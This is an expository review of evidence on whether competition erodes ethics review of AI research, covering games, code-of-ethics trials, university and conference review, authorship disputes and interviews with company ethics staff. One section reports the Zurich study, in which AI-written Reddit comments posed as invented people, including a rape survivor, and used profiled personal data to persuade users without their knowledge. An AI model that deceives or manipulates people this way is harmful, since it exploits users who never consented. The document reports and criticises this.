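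Playing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group, and a player's risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

Under these rules, a player in a nine-round game can expect to earn the following amounts.

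| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | £2.18 | £2.06 | £1.99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so playing Unsafe is hardly a mistake. At 60% and 90%, two players lose a lot if both play Unsafe throughout. But a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and even in the 90% group that round carries only a 10% risk.

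Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses and planned tests in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected Unsafe choices to depend on a player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by having each player choose one of six gambles. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

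The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first players had behaved differently from what their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two. But the three groups played at different times and differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant.

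The findings that give the paper its title are exploratory, meaning that the researchers decided what to look for after seeing the data. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, so someone who makes twenty unrelated comparisons can expect one to pass by luck. Preregistration prevents researchers from picking the lucky one afterwards. An exploratory finding is a good reason to run another experiment, but it is fairly weak evidence on its own.

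The better supported of the exploratory findings is that players tended to copy a rival's Unsafe move. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. At the top of that range, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would go to 70%. But Fernández Domingos and Han had planned a different regression in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others overall. In that regression, the odds rose only about 1.3-fold and the result narrowly missed significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

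If the reaction is real, it shows how ethics review could erode between two labs, with one skipping its review after seeing the other do so. The reaction would also work in the other direction, since by the same figures players were more likely to be careful after a careful move. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms depend on this kind of response.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, leaders were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. That may be partly because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include the most reckless people, which could hide a real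 tendency to gamble when behind.

The setback rule could also produce such a tendency even if players did not fear losing. A player who finishes second keeps the earnings from every round and faces no risk of a setback, so players who expect to lose earn more by choosing Unsafe. An AI company that trails its rivals can still have an accident or a scandal, so the game probably gives players who are behind too little reason to be careful.

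The results also fit poorly with the theory behind the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, at its main setting, predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. The players' actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The model fits these rates only if players often switch strategies at random and success has hardly any influence on which strategies spread. People playing for £2 do not seem to have anything like the sharp thresholds that such models predict.

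### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, mainly studied how language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

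The models also responded to risk in different ways. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which was much closer to the theory than human play was. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time whatever the risk. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what human players and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it was little help in predicting the two OpenAI models, even though GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average.

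Instructions had an even larger effect than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues added a description of the imaginary company's executive to the prompt, using a six-step scale from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, appetite for risk, as measured by their choice of gamble, had almost no relation to Unsafe play.

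A model can give a valid answer without following the game, so it is unclear how much of this is strategy. Pham and colleagues put 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed the share of Unsafe moves by up to 34 percentage points. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and don't offer the models as substitutes for human participants.

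They also reran the analysis of the human players and got almost exactly the original numbers, which confirms that the published calculations are right. Because the rerun used the same 338 people, it is not a replication, and the findings about copying and falling behind still need to be tested on a new sample.

### Competition compared with no competition

Every player in the race game has a rival. The experiment can show how players respond to what a rival does, but without a comparison group that has no rivals, it cannot show whether competition makes people more reckless.

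*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment by the economists Falk and Szech in which participants could give up money to prevent the death of a mouse. More of them did so when they decided individually than when they traded in a market, where traders can excuse a deal by telling themselves that somebody else would make it if they refused. But later experiments with other designs gave inconclusive results, and some cast doubt on whether the original finding was robust and what it meant.

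Huber and colleagues suspected that whether an experiment finds that competition affects moral behaviour depends on how researchers set it up. They invited teams to design an online test of the question, with one group that competes and one that doesn't. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. Huber and colleagues drew 50 of these at random and, in January 2022, ran the 45 that were ready in time. They assigned 18,123 people at random to the designs, about 400 to each.

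The teams had very different ideas of what competition and morality are:

- In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, at 10 pence per correct answer. Those in the competition group got another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than an opponent, so lying helped them win.
- In another, the person who did best at a dull task in a group of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.
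- In a third, members of a group of four received symbolic medals for their performance, and could then add to or take away from one another's money.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse (Cohen's d = −0.086, 95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). The effect is less than half the size that psychologists conventionally call small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had not competed would behave better about 52 times in 100. This may be a slight overestimate, because in four designs people dropped out at different rates in the two groups, and excluding those designs shrinks the effect to −0.066.

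Results differed between the designs by more than chance can explain. The true effect varied with a standard deviation of 0.169, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A new experiment with 400 people could plausibly produce a result anywhere from a substantial harm (−0.48) to a moderate benefit (0.31). Of the 45 designs, seven gave at least suggestive evidence of harm and two of benefit, and the other 36 showed no clear effect.

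This makes it hard to draw a general lesson from the mouse market or the AI race, since each is only one design. It also leaves open what makes competition harmful. A company that skips ethics review to launch sooner most resembles the puzzle design, where misbehaving helps a player win. Twenty-six of the 45 designs had this feature. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in the harm from competition between these and the other 19, although 45 designs are too few to rule one out. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher showed no convincing harm on average.

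Experiments provide only weak support for the claim that competition corrupts people in general. But competition could still make AI companies reckless, because in models of AI races it leads to recklessness without changing anyone's morals.

### Reading a code of ethics

A company that wants its researchers to resist such pressure can give them a code of ethics, which is probably the easiest form of voluntary restraint to adopt. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, has had a code since 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions.

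Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, brief stories that end in a decision, by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. Most of the vignettes came from questions programmers had asked on an online forum about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem or being honest with a customer.

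The ethics code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or for professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

Those results count against the code, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With groups of this size, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more between professionals with the code and those without, on a vignette that divides people evenly. On collecting users' data, the two groups of professionals differed by 13 points, which could be a real effect or noise. The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so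 the experiment measured what the ACM's text adds to a general statement about ethics. A company with no such statement might gain more from the code.

In a later trial, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025, *Codes of ethics in IT*) randomly assigned 225 students and professionals either to see a multimedia version of the 2018 ACM code or not. They too found no measurable difference in how the two groups answered ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals. They describe this exposure as passive and suggest testing more active forms. Outside computing, the results are more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect.

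The study's data hint that knowing about a real case might work better than reading a list of principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 who would. A real case with real consequences may be easier to remember. But the study did not assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news might be more cautious anyway. Only one of the professionals mentioned the scandal, so the result could not be checked in that group.

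The two trials of the ACM code are a reason to doubt that giving researchers an ethics code will change what they do. But neither trial included anyone who would review the participants' answers, so they are very weak evidence about a committee whose approval researchers need.

### From single players to companies

The Volkswagen case shows how much these experiments leave out. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at the company objected to management about the cheating device but did not go to the authorities. By 2017 the scandal had cost Volkswagen $30 billion. Whether the software got built depended on managers who could overrule the engineers, engineers who could have refused or gone public, and regulators who could eventually make the company pay. The vignette only records what each participant says they would do. If 40% of professionals say they would build such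 software, a company's chance of building it isn't necessarily 40%. It could be lower if one objector can stop the work, or higher if managers can ask somebody else.

The race game also leaves out many of the pressures companies face. Its players are anonymous and meet only once, so they have no reputation to protect, whereas a company that breaks a promise must deal with the same customers and staff the next year. The game has no investors who might move their money to the faster player and no law against recklessness. A setback harms only the player who took the risk, so choosing Unsafe isn't obviously an ethical failing. The prize was worth £2 in every group, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a larger one. A prize of billions would make cutting corners more tempting, but it would also give a company more to lose and more reason to pay for advice before taking a risk.

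These experiments also cover only some of the ways competition can affect voluntary review. They can detect something like erosion. They can't detect selection, because no player attracts money or staff from another and nobody goes out of business. They also can't detect substitution, because no player has a project that they could decline and a rival could take up.

Even for erosion, the most relevant experiment is missing. The race game has rivals but no reviewers, and the two trials of the ACM code have neither. Researchers could add a third person to the race who earns nothing from winning and can block a player's Unsafe moves. Some players would have a reviewer while their rivals did not, and some could dismiss their reviewer between rounds. It would be direct evidence of erosion if players dismissed their reviewers more often when their rivals had none, at least among strangers playing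 for a couple of pounds.

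## What ethics review changes in universities and at conferences

Nobody has yet added a reviewer to the race game, but Stanford University has added one to a real competition, for research grants. Since 2020, its Ethics and Society Review has examined proposals for harms to society, to groups within it and to people in other countries. A committee under the Common Rule should not consider these harms. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives grants to the university's AI researchers.

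### Grant money that waits for the review

Applicants to HAI attach a statement of a page or more to the usual proposal. They describe the project's main risks to society, set out principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce them, and explain how the project's design applies those principles. The organisers began asking for the principles because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

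HAI judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each one, including someone from the proposal's broad field and someone from outside it. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals. Every team receives the comments, and the panel asks some teams to respond. Those teams answer in writing or talk to one of the panel's chairs, and often commit to specific changes. The programme's web page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, says this exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel then makes its recommendation, and HAI releases the money only after that.

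The panel only advises HAI, which makes the final decision, but researchers can't ignore the panel because they get no money until the exchange is finished. Bernstein and colleagues tied the review to grants because researchers often seek funding, while most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without the university's ethics committee.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, so that year did not show what HAI would do if the panel recommended against a project HAI wanted to fund.

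Some of the exchanges produced commitments. One large team was developing AI tutors, and the panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would favor those who were easiest to keep over poorer students who drop out more often. The panel also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity throughout.

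Other commitments were weaker. A team building a sensor to detect stress at work recognised that employers could use it for surveillance. The panel asked for specific protections, but the team's reply dealt mainly with keeping data safe during the study. To address what might happen once the sensor was commercialised, the team offered only to explain in every paper it published why the sensor's privacy features were important, and the panel accepted this.

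A proposal on satellite images raised the problem of substitution. Its researchers acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use their models for mass surveillance, but argued that the project added little risk because such governments could already collect the data to build their own. The panel pointed out that this depended on whether those governments would find other datasets more attractive than the project's. It suggested further precautions but did not require a response. The researchers may have been right, but a panel with a week or two and no information about foreign intelligence agencies can hardly check this.

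### How much the projects changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers afterwards, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Of the 26 respondents, 15 (58%) felt the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Four of the six people whose proposals the panel had sent back reported an influence, compared with 11 of the other 20. These groups are too small to show whether the extra exchange with the panel made a difference. Writing the statement and reading the comments may already have accounted for most of the influence.

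The interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of these described significant changes. One of the two was considering rebuilding a project on smart buildings around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect on their design, and another said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

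All of this is self-reported, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that skipped the review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the programme, note that they did not know how researchers had thought about ethics beforehand. They also found that a few had applied to HAI partly because of the review, so the sample may over-represent people who like it. On the other hand, the survey left out the six large grants, which received the most scrutiny. The strongest evidence that the panel contributed something comes from the documents, which show that for 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised risks the researchers had not mentioned. The documents do not establish whether those risks were likely or whether the changes reduced them.

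The programme has since grown. By November 2024 it had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) letter to the National Science Foundation, a major American research funder. The most common risks in HAI's projects were bias (80%), deliberate misuse (61%) and making existing inequities worse (60%).

One project to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic raised concerns about misuse, since the same software could help someone design a poison. The researchers recognised this risk from an example in the statement's template. When the panel asked for stronger precautions, they consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the programme for help, which led it to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

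A two-week delay before a project starts, like the single delay in the growth example, is unlikely to put a research group far behind its competitors. A Stanford researcher who objects to the panel can also apply for funding elsewhere. The letter urges the National Science Foundation to ask all its applicants about possible harms, which would make moving to another funder much harder. A company that pays for its own research has no outside funder to require review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make review a condition of permission to hire staff or interns, but its executives would have to impose that condition on themselves.

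### Why ordinary committees struggle with AI

Few institutions have anything like the Stanford panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) examines how ordinary ethics committees in universities and companies handle AI. The institute, a British research body, worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to review the literature, interview eight experts, and hold workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions.

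They found six problems, most of which concern what committees know and when they are consulted. Members often work unpaid and lack the time or training to assess an AI project. They apply principles from medicine, where a researcher deals with a patient, to projects in which the researcher may see only data about strangers. Newer principles for AI exist, but hardly anyone has turned them into questions committees can ask applicants. When several institutions share a project, their committees may review it separately and by different standards. Committees also usually review a project once, before it begins, although some harms become visible only later.

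The sixth problem is that many companies keep their ethics committees' procedures and decisions secret to protect intellectual property, and hold outside experts to strict non-disclosure agreements. Company labs tend to have more resources than universities, and some have experimented with reviewing research for its effects on society. Their committees could well be better than a university's, but outsiders have little way of finding out.

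Both kinds of committee have approved research that later caused an outcry. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites university projects that claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality from images of people, and a Google research paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighur population. These cases show that review can fail, but not how often it improves or stops a project. The workshops don't show this either, because they collected the opinions of people close to the work, and no one in the study counted committee decisions.

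The institute recommends reviewing risky projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again when they publish. AI conferences were already trying review at the publication stage.

### Checks at the point of publication

Much AI research appears at conferences, which select papers in roughly the same way as journals. In 2020 one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), began requiring every paper to discuss its broader impact, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of this statement, but reviewers could separately flag a paper that raised ethical concerns. *Nature* reported that NeurIPS turned down four papers on ethical grounds that year, out of more than 9,000 submissions.

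*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 impact statements. Authors wrote about topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) concluded that a requirement to write impact statements needs clearer guidance and better incentives for authors to take it seriously. Both studies examined statements written at the end of a project, so neither could show whether the requirement had changed the research.

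In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist covering possible negative effects on society as well as matters such as statistics and the availability of code. That year reviewers referred a few hundred papers to a separate group of ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers but do not make the final decision. The conference later added a code of ethics and began rejecting papers without review if they lacked the checklist. The International Conference on Machine Learning, another large conference, introduced its own impact statement in 2024. Authors who feel that their work has no consequences worth highlighting can easily satisfy the requirement with a standard sentence that the conference supplies.

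The number of rejections may understate the effect of these rules, because a researcher who expects awkward questions might ask for consent earlier or leave a harmful dataset out of the paper. But conference checks, like those of journals, usually come after the research is done, and often after the paper is online, so a rejection punishes the authors without undoing the work. Bernstein and colleagues point out that ethical questions are easier to act on before researchers have settled on their data and methods.

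Companies submit many papers to these conferences, and those papers go through the same checks as everyone else's. But much of what companies do never becomes a submission, including most experiments on users, the training of commercial models, and research kept secret to stay ahead of competitors. Labs also publish many results themselves, for example in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Conference rules don't apply to any of this, and they may even discourage a company from submitting its most questionable work.

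### A warning after the experiment was over

The University of Zurich's persuasion study went to an ethics committee before it began. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online debates. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, so the forum already had a measure of persuasion. The forum's rules prohibited bots and undisclosed AI-written comments.

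Between November 2024 and March 2025, accounts run by the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three approaches, which they assigned to posts at random:

- The AI model saw only the post it was answering.
- The model also received the poster's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from the person's earlier posts.
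- The researchers used a model that they had trained on comments that had previously won deltas.

The researchers checked the comments before posting them but didn't tell the forum's users about the experiment. Some comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a survivor of statutory rape and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in April 2024. The university later told Retraction Watch that the committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The researchers informed nobody until the experiment had ended, and they broke the rule on AI-written comments. They could do this because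 the committee could only make recommendations. The forum's moderators said the researchers also changed the plan after the review, from arguments based on general values to personalised ones, without going back to the committee.

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, and the moderators complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to prevent publication, saying that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk. In late April the moderators told the forum's members about it. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said that its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

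According to the draft, personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, comments based on the post alone 17%, those from the specially trained model 9%, and human comments about 3%. The comparison with humans is rough because it used ordinary forum comments, not replies from people assigned at random. The comparison between the AI approaches is better, and it suggests that profiling people from their old posts, the most intrusive part of the study, added almost nothing to the comments' persuasiveness.

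The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment, saying that the question was important enough to justify it and that asking for consent beforehand would have made the study impractical. The argument about consent has some merit, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may well react differently. A committee with binding power might still have approved the study, since even the Common Rule lets a committee waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done otherwise. But it could have required the researchers to tell people afterwards, forbidden them to invent trauma survivors and made them return for review when the plan changed.

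Withdrawing the paper was a substantial penalty for academics, whose careers depend on publications. But it came after any harm from the comments had been done, as with Facebook's emotion experiment. It also did little to suppress the findings, because the draft was already circulating and journalists had reported its main results.

### OpenAI's tests with the same forum

OpenAI had also been using r/changemyview to measure persuasion, though the two projects treated people very differently. In its system cards for the models o1 (December 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025), OpenAI describes collecting posts from the forum and having its models write replies. Human evaluators rated these alongside replies people had written on Reddit.

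| | University of Zurich | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI's replies appeared | In live discussions on Reddit | In a separate test, not on Reddit |
| Who judged them | Forum users who had posted an opinion | Evaluators recruited for the test |
| Did those people know they were taking part? | No | Yes |
| What the result measures | How often the poster awarded a delta | How often a reply outscored a random human reply |

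OpenAI reported that its models were more persuasive than roughly 80% to 90% of the human replies. That figure isn't comparable with Zurich's 18%, because an evaluator has nothing at stake and can find an argument persuasive without having held the opposite view. Zurich's method came much closer to measuring whether people change their minds in ordinary life, which also made it more intrusive. OpenAI used forum members' posts without asking each of them, but it did not deceive them or try to influence them. The forum's moderators cited OpenAI's work as evidence that researchers could study the question without experimenting on people who had not consented.

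OpenAI's test was more considerate than the University of Zurich's covert experiment, even though the university had an ethics committee and no law required OpenAI to consult one. Review can still make a difference. The Zurich committee identified the main problems a year in advance, and lacked only the power to make anyone address them. OpenAI needed a quick test that it could repeat for each new model, and rating replies offline was probably the cheapest way to get one. Its interests happened to favour the gentler design, but they might not if it wanted to know how persuasive its chatbot is with its own users.

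### A code of authorship in mathematics

OpenAI did not need a journal or conference to accept its persuasion tests. In 2026 mathematicians encountered the same independence from journals and conferences in a dispute about credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It grew out of a meeting of about sixty scholars in Leiden the previous September and had 4,000 signatories, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'IA spaventa anche i matematici*.

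The declaration says that mathematical results should have specific authors who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness, and that only humans should be authors. It also says that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. It makes recommendations to industry as well as to mathematicians, institutions and governments. However, it is a scholarly code, not a form of ethics review, and companies that haven't signed it have made no commitment to follow it.

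Publishers' rules are stricter. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery requires every author to be an identifiable human and does not currently allow collective authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in a newsletter critical of the AI industry, points out that OpenAI would therefore have to name human authors to publish in the association's journals.

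OpenAI has mostly not named individual authors on its mathematics papers. When one of its models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, shortly before the declaration appeared, the paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck argued that the whole company had contributed and that it would be wrong to single out those who worked on the last stage. Computational Complexity agreed in that case but expected harder cases to follow. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*. Revue21's *Maths et IA* notes that they carried no authors' names.

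OpenAI has a serious argument for leaving out human authors. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* expresses respect for the declaration's signatories but maintains that putting human names on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent who did the work. The declaration's own concern about proper attribution gives this argument some support. The company says its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

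Silicon Reckoner anonymously quotes one of the declaration's authors, who considered it a clever political move to accept all the responsibility and none of the credit. The more practical question is what a company's responsibility means when no named person's reputation depends on the proof. CNA reports that OpenAI has retracted some of the October papers because of mistakes, which is at least what a responsible author would do.

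Anthropic's practice is somewhat closer to the declaration. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis under his own name and credited the company's model, Claude, with a large part in it. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that he published it on his personal website as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, rather than as a conventional paper. Two organisations independently confirmed the proof.

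The companies' departure from the declaration is harder to defend on openness. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a meeting in London in October 2026 at which mathematicians complained that labs were not keeping their promises to be more transparent. OpenAI had just announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but was withholding all 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, which is a respectable reason to wait but would also have been a reason to delay the announcement. OpenAI did release the AI's output for two other results announced the same day, so that experts could study it.

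It isn't clear that competition explains any of this. OpenAI says it leaves out human names for the sake of honesty, and it does not cite pressure from rivals. But the companies are racing. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same 1979 conjecture in complexity theory within hours of each other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links to both papers in the companies' repositories, where no editor could have asked for an author's name or delayed the release.

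University mathematicians still need to publish in journals and keep their colleagues' good opinion, so a code influences them more. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The declaration, which asks for such disclosure, came out between those months. But mathematicians were also using AI far more by August, and the figures don't show how much of the rise came from greater honesty and how much from greater use.

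## What ethics boards and safety teams change inside companies

Stanford's panel has some power over researchers because they must respond to it to get their grants. Reviewers inside a company have only the powers that its executives or directors give them, which vary a good deal by type of reviewer.

### Who reviews AI projects in a company

| Form of review | Who appoints it | What it usually sees | Can it stop a project? |
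|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory board | Executives, who pick experts from outside | Whatever the executives bring to it | No, but its members can object in public or resign |
| Internal research review | Managers, often with legal and policy staff | Papers or proposals that staff have to submit | Often, unless a senior executive overrules it |
| Ethics or safety team | Executives, who hire it as staff | Products and models that other teams show it, by choice or because a rule requires it | Seldom without an executive's backing |
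| Committee of the board of directors | The directors | Test results and summaries from managers | Yes, if the directors have given it that power |

Reviewers in medicine must meet stricter requirements. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, cites the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for medical research. Under the declaration, an ethics committee must be independent of the researcher and the sponsor, and must have the right to monitor ongoing studies. Researchers may not change a study's plan without the committee's approval.

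A company's own ethics team cannot be independent of the research sponsor, because the company is both its employer and the sponsor. An outside board is more independent, but it usually knows less and can't block anything. A committee of directors can have real power and some independence. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety and security committee since 2024 that can delay a model's release. But directors meet only occasionally, and they learn about test results mostly from the managers whose work they are supposed to check.

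Some companies combine these forms. A small minority of the people interviewed for Ali, Christin and colleagues' (2023) *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at companies where every product team had to complete an impact assessment before development began. If the assessment marked the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. This process is the closest to a university ethics committee in any of the interview studies.

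### What people in these jobs reported

Most of what outsiders know about ethics work inside companies comes from interviews. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. Nearly all said that outside criticism was a main reason their jobs existed. Their colleagues were rewarded for launching products, raising revenue and getting more clicks. When people in ethics roles met, they nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in the annual reviews that decide careers in Silicon Valley.

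Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and found that relying on measurement could hinder ethics staff. One interviewee, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to assess whether slowing users down would make its AI products more responsible. To persuade anyone, the intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money without the change than with it. The intern never saw evidence that strong, so the company kept favouring engagement.

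Reviewers seldom had the power to require changes. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked as individuals rather than in a team. Most commonly, their organisations acted only in response to outside pressure, such as bad press or legal requirements. Several created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for use. Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, and one recommendation from it was to create veto powers at different levels of an organisation.

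Without a veto, ethics staff relied on persuasion. One of Ali's interviewees avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Persuasion works best between people who know each other, but companies kept reorganizing their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Advice at the design stage could shape a product, but teams often asked for it after they had trained the model, when any change threatened the launch date. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

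Objecting could be personally risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to end up as the whistle-blower, with nothing to protect him, if something went wrong near a launch. Interviewees said this pressure was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined to be interviewed because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore miss those with the most to lose, and it may also miss contented people who saw no reason to talk to a researcher.

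Few of these accounts concern competitors directly. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company that follows rules that "kind of don't even exist" puts itself at a disadvantage. Others thought young companies could not spare the money for ethics work until they were profitable. In Ali's study, the pressure came mostly from launch dates that executives had set to beat investors' expectations. Investors may well be watching the competition, but a company without a close rival can also set unreasonable deadlines.

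### Later studies

Many companies had barely begun this work at the time of the earliest interviews. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. By then some teams had their own engineers, designers and product managers, but they still had no authority over products and had to find colleagues willing to accept their help. One scientist, at a company with relatively established practices, said the team had joined each of its recent projects at a different stage and with different access to information.

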